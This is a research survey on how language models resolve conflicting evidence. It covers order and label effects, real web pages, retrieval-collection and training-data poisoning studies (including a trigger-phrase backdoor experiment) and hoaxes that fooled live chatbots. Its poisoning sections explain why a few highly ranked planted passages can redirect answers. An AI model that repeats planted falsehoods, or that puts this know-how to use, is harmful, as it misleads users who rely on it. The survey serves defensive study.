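These results concern how balanced a summary is, not which of two factual claims a model accepts. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) tested which of two options Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model, would choose. Two short texts recommended different options, such as the project-management methods "Agile" and "Waterfall". Fitch swapped the order of the texts and the option each one recommended, so that the model's general preference for a word would cancel out.

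The model favoured the first text in all ten versions of the test. Moving a text from second to first place multiplied the odds that the model chose its option by between 1.4 and 5.9, depending only on the wording. The preference was generally stronger when the two texts were identical apart from the option they recommended. When order and a label such as "Official Guideline" or "Team Update" favoured different texts, the label had about four times as much influence. The test used only 13 pairs of project-management terms, so the exact ratio may not apply elsewhere.

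Order may matter more when a model does its own searching. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), agents saw a page of results with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. Putting the wrong document first instead of the right one made nine of ten models choose the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The tenth model, Fable, had too many missing responses to tell whether order affected its answers.

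When the researchers supplied all five documents in full, they detected an order effect in only one model. This suggests that an agent's choice of what to read contributes to the effect, though the two tests also differed in how much evidence the models had. Several of the searching agents declined to choose an answer in most trials.

Declining to choose is often the best response when the evidence is evenly split, but many models rarely do so. Schuster and colleagues repeated their experiment with "Can't be answered" as an option. With two conflicting tables and no sources, nothing favoured either value, yet nine of the 13 models gave this option an average probability of 20% or less. The other four, which were among the larger models, gave it between 30% and 59%.

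Some recent models can combine opposing evidence well when it is easy to compare. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) took laboratory results that supported a claim and created mirror images of them, for example by reversing the direction of a change in gene activity. Each model received the two results separately and then together. Under Bayes' rule, the change in log-odds from the pair should equal the sum of the changes from each result alone. The average difference from this sum was 0.26 decibels for GPT-5.6 Sol (a factor of about 1.06 in the odds) and 1.55 decibels for Claude Opus 5 (a factor of about 1.43).

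Both errors are small compared with the effects of repetition in the older models, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The test used only one result on each side, so it did not measure whether these models count a duplicated result twice. Testing that would require adding an exact copy of one result and checking whether the odds change.

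## Experiments with real web pages

Researchers wrote or generated most of the documents in the experiments described so far. Many real web pages are long, vague or irrelevant, and few contradict each other as clearly as two passages that ChatGPT generated for an experiment. The biases found in these experiments may be weaker, or different, in an ordinary search.

### What a search returns

Outright falsehoods seem to be rare among top search results. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), annotators read about nine results for each of 458 searches. They marked 297 of the searches as having conflicting results, counting cases as mild as one page adding to another, but found misinformation in only five. The paper attributes this to search engines ranking unreliable pages lower. The researchers chose the queries, so these proportions don't describe searches in general.

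Web pages also disagree on simple factual questions. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, searched Google for the answers to about 1,500 unambiguous questions. For about a quarter of them, the top ten results supported more than one answer. Only 29% of those disputed questions had an answer that at least half of the results supported, so the clear majorities that experimenters create are fairly unusual in real results.

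Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared real search results with made-up conflicts. They took 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites, searched Google and Bing for each, and used a ranking program to select the most relevant passages. Human annotators then labelled whether each passage supported or refuted the claim. The resulting dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 claim-passage pairs. Half of the passages did not clearly support or refute the claim, or lacked enough information to settle it, and the made-up datasets contain no such passages.

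Conflicts with memory were also less common in DRUID, where 58% of the supporting passages conflicted with Llama 3.1 8B's memory. The figure was 97% for supporting passages in CounterFact, a set of one-sentence falsehoods, and 71% for refuting passages in ConflictQA, the set that Xie and colleagues made. The comparison is rough because it mixes supporting and refuting passages. The rate in everyday searches is probably lower still, since fact-checkers pick claims that somebody doubts.

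### How far real passages move a model

Hagström and colleagues also measured how much each passage changed a model's answer. They asked the model whether the claim was true, false or undecided, first without the passage and then with it. They expressed the change in each answer's probability as a share of the largest possible change in that direction, counting it as positive if it went in the direction the passage supported. They then averaged the three values to get the score.

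Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the probability of "False" rises from 20% to 60%, half of the possible rise. If "True" falls from 70% to 35% and "None" from 10% to 5%, both have also moved half as far as they could, so the score is 0.5. A negative score means the model's probabilities moved away from the answer the passage supports.

In both made-up sets, passages that supported a claim influenced the models much more than passages that refuted it, and the refuting passages often had negative scores. Negative scores were rare for the real passages. Supporting passages had less effect there than in the made-up sets, and refuting passages had more.

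In ConflictQA, the supporting passages agree with the model's memory, so their advantage looks like confirmation bias. But supporting passages had the same advantage in CounterFact, where they contradict what models remember. In both datasets, the supporting passages agree with the claim in the question. This weakens the case for a strong confirmation bias, although DRUID is not a direct test, because the analysis sorted passages by their stance on the claim and not by whether they matched memory. Each trial used one passage, so the experiments did not test the majority effect, and they did not test popularity either. They covered only two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B.

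### Real documents that correct a wrong memory

Most experiments on memory start with a model that is right and show it a false document. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, started with a model that was wrong and showed it a correct document. They took six standard question sets that pair each question with a real passage containing the answer, and kept the questions that a model got wrong without the passage. For example, a model might say that the inventor Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, when the passage says it was cholera. A separate program removed cases in which the model's answer did not contradict the passage.

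On average, Llama2-7B kept the wrong answer in only 1.6% of cases, Mixtral-8x7B in 2.2% and GPT-3.5 in 3.5%. The models gave the right answer in 77% to 81% of cases and changed to some other answer in the rest. When the researchers checked 100 of Mixtral's other answers by hand, 42 were wrong only in format and another 23 were correct.

On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 kept its wrong answer 1.7% of the time, whereas Jin and colleagues had reported 50.7% for ChatGPT on the same questions. Jin and colleagues used documents from a search program, while the passages given to GPT-3.5 always contained the answer. The scoring also differed, which matters a lot. When Kortukov and colleagues skipped their filter and accepted only exact matches, Llama2-7B appeared to keep its answer in 2% to 9% of cases, and its apparent success rate fell to between 29% and 64%.

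In the few failures, the passage often contained the wrong answer that the model remembered. For example, one passage says that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl halftime show with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. A model that had answered "Beyoncé" without the passage might find her name there and repeat it. When a passage mentioned the wrong answer, the chance that the model would keep it rose by 4 to 11 percentage points for Llama2-7B, depending on the question set, and by 2 to 21 points for GPT-3.5.

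To test whether the name was responsible, the researchers blanked out part of it. On Natural Questions, the rate at which Llama2-7B kept its answer fell from 1.4% to 0.7%. But the model mostly switched to a different wrong answer and did not give more right ones, so some of these passages were probably just hard for it to read.

They also added the wrong answer to the end of every passage, after the words "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Llama2-7B then kept its wrong answer in 12.0% of cases, up from 0.4%. This is a large effect for text that a reader would ignore. However, part of it may come from placing any plausible name next to the question, whether or not the model remembered that name. A comparison using wrong names the model did not remember would give better evidence about memory.

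Real web pages often mention an old answer alongside the current one. In a test of questions whose answers change over time, the model's memorised answer appeared on 23% to 33% of the pages that gave the current answer. For example, a report that Spain beat Argentina in the World Cup final has to name Argentina, the old answer.

These results confirm that memory affects how models read a document, but they weaken the claim that models stick to what they have memorised. They apply only when the model is given a single document that is relevant and correct. Many of the wrong answers may also have been guesses, which are easier to correct than firm misconceptions. The experiment did not test the effects of popularity or majority support.

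### Which of two real pages a model sides with

Models face a harder case when two real web pages disagree. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) used GPT-4 to write contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for pages on each side, used two language models to label each page's position, and extracted the passage most relevant to the question. The LLaMA-2 tests used 2,208 of these passages, covering 238 questions.

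A model then read each pair of "yes" and "no" passages twice, once in each order, and had to choose an answer each time. A passage's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model chose the answer that passage supported. For example, if a passage was paired with six opposing passages and the model chose its answer in nine of the twelve trials, its win rate was 75%.

The best predictor of a win was how closely the passage's content matched the question, as measured by a program that compares meanings. This held for LLaMA-2, Vicuna, WizardLM and Claude Instant, but not for GPT-4. Sharing words with the question also helped a little. Ease of reading and variety of vocabulary made no difference.

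These are correlations, so the researchers also edited the passages. Adding the sentence "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, raised the win rate substantially, although it added no evidence. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a more objective tone had no effect or made it lose more often. The researchers compared each edited passage with the same passage ending in "Thanks for reading!", so the gain from the first edit did not come simply from adding a sentence.

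The models were not necessarily wrong to ignore the added references, since a language model had inserted them. But a reader who can't check a reference would normally still give it some weight, and these models gave it none. The passages came without web addresses, dates or headings, so the models couldn't recognise a trustworthy publisher.

Some of the pages did not really disagree, either. For example, two pages on whether coral snakes live in Africa described different groups of snakes. In such cases, the passage that matches the question more closely may well be the better source.

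Wan and colleagues told the models to use only the supplied text and showed them one passage per side, so the experiment did not test for bias toward memorised, popular or majority-supported claims. Its results do fit one explanation that Tan and colleagues gave for why models prefer machine-written passages, namely that these passages match the question more closely.

Hagström and colleagues found that a passage's similarity to the claim correlated only weakly with its influence in DRUID. Their models read one passage at a time, and relevance may matter more when a rival passage is present. In both studies, references to outside sources made little difference.

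### Shifting the balance of arguments

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested how the number of arguments on each side affects a model's position. They collected about a thousand human-written arguments on 107 disputed questions from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. Each model stated its position when given no arguments, arguments on one side only, three against one, and equal numbers on both sides. They used six neutral wordings of each question and repeated every test 15 times. Five models answered all the questions, and four more answered the ten on which those five disagreed most.

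Positions generally moved in proportion to the share of arguments on each side. Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal 100% of the time after reading only arguments in favour, and 93% after reading three in favour and one against. It was less consistent in the other direction, opposing removal 97% of the time after reading only opposing arguments but 59% when one argument in favour was added.

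This confirms that models respond to the number of arguments on each side when the texts are real, and three different arguments give more reasons than one. But a single argument sometimes outweighed three. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, it judged the law's effects negatively in every trial. With three arguments against and one in favour, it did so in 6.7% of trials. If the model already leaned towards the law, this could be confirmation bias, where one supporting document was enough to restore its original view.

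In 222 of 575 combinations of model and question, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time when given no arguments. Every model that answered the full set of questions had some on which even one-sided arguments did not sway it. Llama 3.1 8B became 12 percentage points more favourable to a ban on TikTok when given only arguments against it.

The researchers describe the models as open-minded on most issues, but their score suggests that full reversals were uncommon. The score runs from 0 to 100 and counts only changes that flip the model's most frequent answer. A model that began with a unanimous view and completely reversed it whenever most of the arguments opposed it would score 33. The five models scored between 5.2 and 7.1 on the full set. The highest score on the ten most disputed questions was 10.6, for Grok 3.

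These are matters of opinion, so a change of position is not an error, and the results provide little evidence about how models respond to false claims. The study did not test the effect of popularity.

### Reliable sites and unreliable figures

Ashkinaze and colleagues let models revise a numerical answer after seeing a figure attributed to a news site, using the names of real sites but not their pages. They made each figure by multiplying the true one by a third, a half, one, two or three, and chose the site independently of whether the figure was right. The correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the revisions was near zero, but it combined questions with answers on very different scales, which could hide a real effect. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing two sites paired with the same figure for the same question.

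| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong figure | Revised more for the more helpful figure | Revised more for the more reliable site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58% | 48% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 51% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 55% | 51% |

Chance is 50% in the last two columns. No model favoured the more reliable site more than 52% of the time, so scale does not explain the weak result. Two newer small models gave similar results when the researchers presented the figure as a retrieved snippet.

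Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 40% is worse than chance, possibly because the model accepts whatever it reads. Such a model revises its answer most when it reads figures far from that answer, and if its original answer was about right, those figures are the least accurate.

GPT-5 was much better than older models at keeping a right answer, a case where relying on memory protects against misinformation. Across all models, though, a wrong answer moved further from the truth in 22% of trials and closer to it in 21%. Models also used the figures better on question sets where their memory was already more accurate. That fits the idea that models are more exposed to misinformation on obscure subjects, but the study measured the popularity of the news sites, not of the subjects. Each trial had only one outside claim, so the study could not test the majority effect or a preference between documents.

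### The price of realism

Using real web pages makes an experiment more relevant but its results harder to interpret. For example, a current model might read ten search results and answer that Spain holds the World Cup. Most of the pages give this answer, including the highest-ranked ones, the model may have memorised it from similar pages, and it is true. Researchers can't tell from the answer alone which of these factors determined it.

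Researchers can separate these factors only in cases where they point to different answers, and such cases are scarce. Suppose that in 90 of 100 real questions, most pages agree with the model's memorised answer. If the model gives the majority answer in seven of the other ten, its true rate in such cases could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Those ten questions are also unlikely to be typical, since many will concern recent changes or common misconceptions.

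*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 on 611 fact-checked claims on which Google's top results disagreed. Having the model judge the passages one at a time and then taking a majority vote gave the right verdict 79.9% of the time. Rejecting every claim would have scored almost the same, 79.5%, because 486 of the claims were false. On a measure that gives true and false claims equal weight, voting scored 46 out of 100, compared with 66 when the model read the passages together. When it read them together, the model was evidently doing something other than counting passages, but the experiment does not show what.

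Even the reference answers used to score models can depend on what most pages say. Liu and colleagues asked annotators which of the conflicting answers was correct and why, and the most common reason was that more pages supported it. If researchers score models against these judgements, a model that follows the majority will look accurate partly because the annotators did the same.

Features of the pages also tend to occur together. In DRUID, refuting passages from fact-checking sites had more influence than other passages. Fact-checking articles address the claim directly, state a verdict firmly and often appear after the claim has spread. Any of these features could explain the greater influence, and Hagström and colleagues warn that their correlations cannot identify the cause.

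Ashkinaze and colleagues avoided this overlap by making reliability and accuracy independent, which would not be possible with real pages. The drawback is that a reliable newspaper in their experiment is as likely as a disreputable site to give a figure three times too high. Trusting reliable newspapers would therefore help a model on the web but not in this experiment.

A useful compromise is to start with real text and change one thing. Wan and colleagues added a sentence to a page, and Kortukov and colleagues blanked out a name. Triedman and Shmatikov kept the arguments as people had written them and changed only how many appeared on each side. These experiments provide the best evidence about cause and effect in real text, but the edited pages and chosen mixtures are not quite what a search would return.

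Experiments with real web pages have tested popularity bias the least. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a GPT-4o model handled conflicting results better when the question asked for a person than when it asked for a time or place. They suggest that models have seen well-known names more often in training and can use that memory to choose between pages, but they did not test this. A proper test would need famous and obscure subjects with equally good evidence on each side, but such pairs are hard to find because famous subjects usually have more and better pages.

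## Experiments that plant false claims in training data and search collections

Researchers seldom know how much false text from real web pages has reached a model, or by which route. To control both, some experiments take a private copy of a system, add planted claims (falsehoods meant for a model to repeat) to its training text or its searchable documents, and compare its answers with those of an unaltered copy.

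### False documents in a search collection

In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write one false document per question and added these documents to two search collections. They searched 21 million Wikipedia passages for answers to 1,500 questions from Natural Questions, and 3.3 million news passages for answers to 1,534 questions about COVID-19. The false documents never made up more than about 0.1% of either collection.

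In one version of the test, GPT-3.5 wrote background text that was meant to be useful but contained mistakes of its own. In three others, it wrote text supporting a wrong answer that the researchers had chosen. The researchers tested four systems, each combining a search program with a model that answered from the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of them. FiD is a model built to answer from many passages at once.

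| System | Questions | Nothing added | Accidental errors | Deliberate falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search with FiD | Wikipedia | 49.7 | 47.4 | 30.5 to 42.8 |
| Vector search with FiD | News | 23.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 to 19.3 |
| Word matching with GPT-3.5 | Wikipedia | 28.2 | 28.3 | 3.5 to 22.6 |
| Word matching with GPT-3.5 | News | 32.6 | 19.8 | 8.6 to 24.7 |

Across all four systems, deliberate falsehoods reduced the number of correct answers by 14% to 87%. Accidental errors did little harm on the Wikipedia questions but reduced correct answers by 15% to 39% on the news questions. These scores count only correct answers, so they do not show how many of the wrong answers were the planted one.

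People would not have been much help in removing the documents. When three college students tried to tell 50 of the deliberate fakes from 50 Wikipedia passages, they were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why ranking matters more than volume

A share of 0.1% can do this much damage because the answering model receives only the top-ranked passages. A planted claim therefore only has to dominate those few passages out of millions.

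In one version of the Wikipedia test, the researchers added about 1,700 passages to the 21 million. Ten passages drawn at random would include a planted one for fewer than one question in a thousand, but the vector search placed at least one in its top ten for 50% of the questions. The word-matching program had a planted passage in its top ten for between 29% and 97% of the Wikipedia questions, depending on the kind of falsehood. Each planted document was about one of the questions, so it closely matched that question, and neither search program checked whether a passage was true.

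Pan and colleagues also tried giving the answering model more passages, hoping that genuine ones would dilute the false ones. This hardly helped, and sometimes made the loss of accuracy worse. They suggest that the models rely on a few highly relevant passages no matter how many they receive.

Planted claims generally did more damage on the news questions, where the search had more trouble finding correct passages. The vector search found a passage containing the right answer among its top 100 for 83% of the Wikipedia questions but only 58% of the news questions. The first such passage ranked 8th on average for Wikipedia and 18th for news. Questions that many passages answer correctly therefore have some protection, because those passages can keep planted ones out of the top results. But later work has shown that a few passages aimed at a particular question can be enough to change the answer,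 even in a collection of millions.

Pan and colleagues tested older systems, and newer models respond differently. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) reports tests of six models on collections containing several kinds of planted passage. On Natural Questions, open models from the Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families often gave the planted answer. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini mostly declined to answer, and GPT-4o-mini fell in between. Declining is safer than repeating a falsehood, but the user still doesn't get the right answer, so an attacker who only wanted to suppress a fact would have succeeded.

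### False text in training data

Text planted on the web enters a model's training data only if a developer's program collects the page and the text survives filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to estimate how much planted text gets through, and concludes that poisoning training data this way is feasible. The other experiments here add falsehoods directly to the training text, so they measure the damage planted text does once it is in, but not how likely it is to get in.

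In the most widely reported experiment, described in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues put false medical articles into the Pile, a public training collection. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 articles, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Clinicians judged the harm without knowing which model had written each text. Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the damaged models, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works.

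The figure of 0.001% makes the dose look smaller than it was. Nearly all of a general training collection is about other subjects, and a sentence about football does not contradict a false one about vaccines. The false share of the text about vaccines would be more informative, and it must have been many times higher. The effect was also modest and concerned harmful text in general, so it does not show that the model learned to give a particular false answer reliably.

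In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues measured how many harmful documents it takes to make a model respond in a certain way to a trigger phrase. The number stayed nearly constant as the training set grew, so a larger training set gives little protection against this attack. But the result doesn't show how many pages it would take to change a fact that a model has already learned. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger phrase, so nothing else in training teaches the model a competing response, whereas the correct capital of France appears on a vast number of pages.

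### Raising the share of false text

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, controlled how much of the text about each fact was false. They continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-established facts, such as the fastest animal (the cheetah) or the atomic number of gold (79). Each fact appeared in many wordings and styles, from forum posts to encyclopedia entries. A fixed share of the passages gave a plausible wrong answer, such as "tiger" or "78".

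| False share of the text | Answers that gave the planted claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 to 9% |
| 50% | 27 to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and about 64% at most |

The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% when at least half of the passages are false, but the detailed results reach it only when 90% are false. When the models received equal numbers of true and false passages, they gave the planted answer in only about a third of cases. Their earlier training probably helped, since it favoured the true answer.

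Between 25% and 35% of answers matched neither claim, and this share changed little as the proportion of false claims rose. The models mostly switched from right answers to planted ones without showing uncertainty in between. For a single fact, the switch was often abrupt and followed a long stretch of training in which the model's preference had hardly changed, so a check shortly beforehand would have found nothing wrong.

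The false claim carried over only partly when the researchers asked in Russian about facts that the models had trained on in English. The models also gave fewer right answers in Russian, but they replaced them with unclear answers more often than with the planted one.

The training text contained only the test facts, which probably damaged the models' general abilities. After about 300 steps, the models could still generate fluent arguments for a planted answer. After 1,000 steps, their explanations often broke down into repetition and fragments, and their scores on a test of common sense fell sharply. The percentages in the table show how the effect grows with the false share, but they could be quite different in a real update, where most of the text would be on other subjects.

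### Whether popular or obscure facts give way first

When a document contradicts a fact that a model has learned, the model is more likely to keep to that fact if its subject is popular. In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) tested whether the same is true when the contradiction is in the training data. They chose ten pairs of topics, each with a popular and an obscure topic from the same field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They measured popularity by Google searches and Wikipedia page views. They then fine-tuned models (trained finished models further) on questions and answers that contained a false date, place or name.

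After fine-tuning on 200 false samples, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on the altered details rose by 34.9 percentage points for popular topics and 53.6 points for obscure ones. The rises were smaller when the false samples made up 1% or 2% of the fine-tuning text and the rest was ordinary Wikipedia text, but the gap between popular and obscure topics remained.

Larger models were less susceptible to the false claims. At the same dose, errors about popular topics rose 37% more in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters than in models with 70 or 72 billion, and errors about obscure topics rose 64% more. Models compressed to save computing power were more vulnerable than the originals. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model stores a frequently repeated fact in several places, so that some copies survive when training alters others. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not locate the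 copies.

False samples about a popular topic also raised errors about related topics, whereas those about an obscure topic mostly affected only that topic. When errors about Nvidia had risen by about 42 points, errors about its rival AMD had risen by about 15, although none of the false samples were about AMD.

Churina and colleagues report the opposite pattern, with common, concrete facts shifting more than specialised ones. Peng and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point because they chose matched pairs to test it, while Churina and colleagues noticed the pattern afterwards among 52 facts that were nearly all well known. The two studies also used different measures. Peng and colleagues counted wrong answers, while Churina and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of the true and false answers, a measure that can drop further when a model starts out very sure of a fact.

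### From false answers to wrong decisions

A model that gives a false answer when asked directly may not use it in other tasks. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements per fact. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models on matching true statements.

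Each model then played a game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the planted one. A simple program with no geographic data sends the model seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" Each city has its own pattern of correct answers, and the program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. Any two patterns differ in four places, so a single wrong answer can't change the result.

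The table gives percentages for five of the models. In the direct test, the researchers checked which of the two capitals the model gave a higher probability as the ending of a sentence.

| Model | Planted capital preferred in direct test | Planted capital picked in game, after true / false training | Right capital picked, after true / false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 | 6.9 / 21.3 | 56.5 / 34.4 |
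| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 / 2.8 | 95.8 / 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 / 13.4 | 88.1 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 / 2.7 | 99.4 / 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 / 6.4 | 84.2 / 78.9 |

All eight models almost always preferred the planted capital in the direct test, but false training raised that capital's win rate in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The program's tolerance for single errors explains part of the difference, but not all of it, because on single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model gave the answer that fit the planted one only 42% of the time. Unlike the game, the direct test resembled the training sentences, so the models may have learned the wording more than a fact they could apply.

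Training on false claims also caused mistakes with no obvious connection to the planted answer. Gemma-2-9B picked the right capital 26 percentage points less often, but picked the planted one only 10 points more often. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the city whose pattern best matches all of them can be a third one.

A model can prefer the true answer when tested directly and still make worse decisions. After 500 false statements per fact, each of the two smallest models preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the right city to the planted one, and for 12 of the 18 such boards for the second-smallest model.

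Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook users posted that more than 180 people had been arrested for arson in New South Wales. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on text that included 100 passages from such posts, under 2% of the total, and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The claim that there had been arson arrests appeared as fact in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

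Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so checking the model's output for that number would have missed about half of them. Others said 13 or 133. In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, and the model learned the false story from the phrase "arrests for arson" even when it appeared with the correct figure of 24. This part of the study covers one story and one model, so it shows that a model can repeat a false claim without its original details, but not how often that happens.

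### The two routes compared

Planting a false claim in a search collection takes far less text than planting it in training data. In the collections that Pan and colleagues used, one false document per question was enough to do serious damage. The training experiments used hundreds or thousands of false passages for each fact or topic. Most of them added the passages after the model's main training had finished, when no later text could weaken their effect, so planting a claim in the main training text might take more. These amounts are for closed collections. On the open web, a planted page must also outrank genuine ones, which tests of live chatbots examine.

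A document planted in a search collection affects answers as soon as the search program can find it and for as long as it ranks well, without changing the model's parameters. A claim planted in training text has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, which may take months, but it then remains for as long as people use that model. Further training on other subjects does not reliably remove it. In Tian and Rizoiu's study, Qwen models began their answers with the planted city on 121 of 165 prompts before such training and on 146 after 2,048 steps of it. Chang and colleagues had earlier seen newly learned facts fade under similar conditions, but they had trained their models on each passage at most ten times.

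Removing a false document from the search index stops it from affecting later searches. The main difficulty is finding it, and *Needle-in-RAG* describes a method for tracing a false answer back to the characters in a retrieved document that produced it. When a model learns a false claim in training, there is no retrieved document to inspect, and ordinary benchmarks do little to reveal the problem. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, training Llama-3.1-8B on 200 false samples lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 68.3 to 67.6.

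Churina and colleagues restored up to 57% of the damaged answers by copying part of an undamaged model's internal state into the damaged model. This helped locate the damage, but a developer who still had the undamaged model could use it instead of repairing the damaged one.

Training a model on the truth can fail to repair the damage done by false training data. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced true statements about capitals with false ones, then trained the models on the correct capitals. Afterwards, the models preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but picked it in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than chance. Models that received the same correction without the false training picked it in 88.4% of games. The models trained on false statements rarely picked the planted city after correction, but they had largely lost the ability to answer the yes-or-no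 questions and said "true" about half the time whatever the right answer was. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, game accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The severe failure comes from three runs with one small model, so it may not be typical.

Systems that keep learning from the news combine both routes. Metales and colleagues simulated one in which a language model reads the reports of each claim and decides whether another model should learn it. They inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and let the false ones spread in copies. Without filtering of copies, phi4 approved 57% to 67% of the false claims and Llama 3.2 56% to 62%. Several copies of one false report, which would otherwise have misled a model for a single answer, could therefore cause another model to learn the claim.

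If models favour pages that agree with what they have memorised, a false claim learned in training could make them more likely to accept documents that repeat it. In the *CONFLICTBANK* experiments, a correct document was enough to restore models' correct answers, but the models were not also shown pages repeating the false claim.

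## Tests of live chatbots: hoaxes and audits

A few people have published hoaxes on the open web and then questioned commercial chatbots to see whether the false claims appeared in their answers. Journalists and fact-checkers also run audits, in which they ask chatbots about false claims already in circulation and score the answers.

### An invented eye condition

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and pink eyelids. They described it in two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts studies before peer review. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts the experiment, drawing on an April 2026 report in *Nature*.

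The team made the preprints obviously fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes its participants as "made-up individuals" and credits its funding to a Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for work in "advanced trickery". It also gets the science wrong, giving the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red, and reporting results for skin types Q and Z on a scale that goes from I to VI.

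Chatbots described bixonimania as real anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition. Some of the questions named bixonimania, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

A patient who only described the symptoms would have had to persist to get the false diagnosis. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

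She had designed the hoax to get into training data through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. But the dates suggest that at least some of the answers came from search, because a few weeks or months is very little time for new text to get into a finished model. The April answers must have drawn on the blog posts or the other preprint, since the server didn't post *Bixonimania* until 6 May 2024.

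The hoax also misled people. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, November 2024) called bixonimania "an emerging form" of dark circles under the eyes. Its only source for this was the fake preprint, whose title in the reference list ends with "an r-BS design". The peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published the paper and later retracted it, according to the Nurse.org article *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. The preprint server did not withdraw *Bixonimania* until 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it.

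Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made language models treat bixonimania as more real. The new paper repeated the claim without adding evidence, but a search program or model that gives extra weight to peer-reviewed journals would count it as better support than the original.

### A hot-dog-eating champion

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain fooled chatbots with even less effort in February 2026. He put an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website and ranked himself first, citing an invented championship in South Dakota. The article took him 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day Gemini, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim, though Anthropic's Claude did not. The claim can only have reached these chatbots so quickly through search.

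Germain said in an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, then published a page naming herself the winner of a later contest in Paris. The chatbot she tried still named Germain as champion. By then his claim had appeared on his own site, in a few blog posts and in a BBC article that explained it was false. He suspects that this coverage gave his version an advantage.

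If he is right, an article that exposes a hoax can also help it spread. The repetition effect would produce this result, but so would a search program that ranked Germain's pages higher. One failed imitation isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

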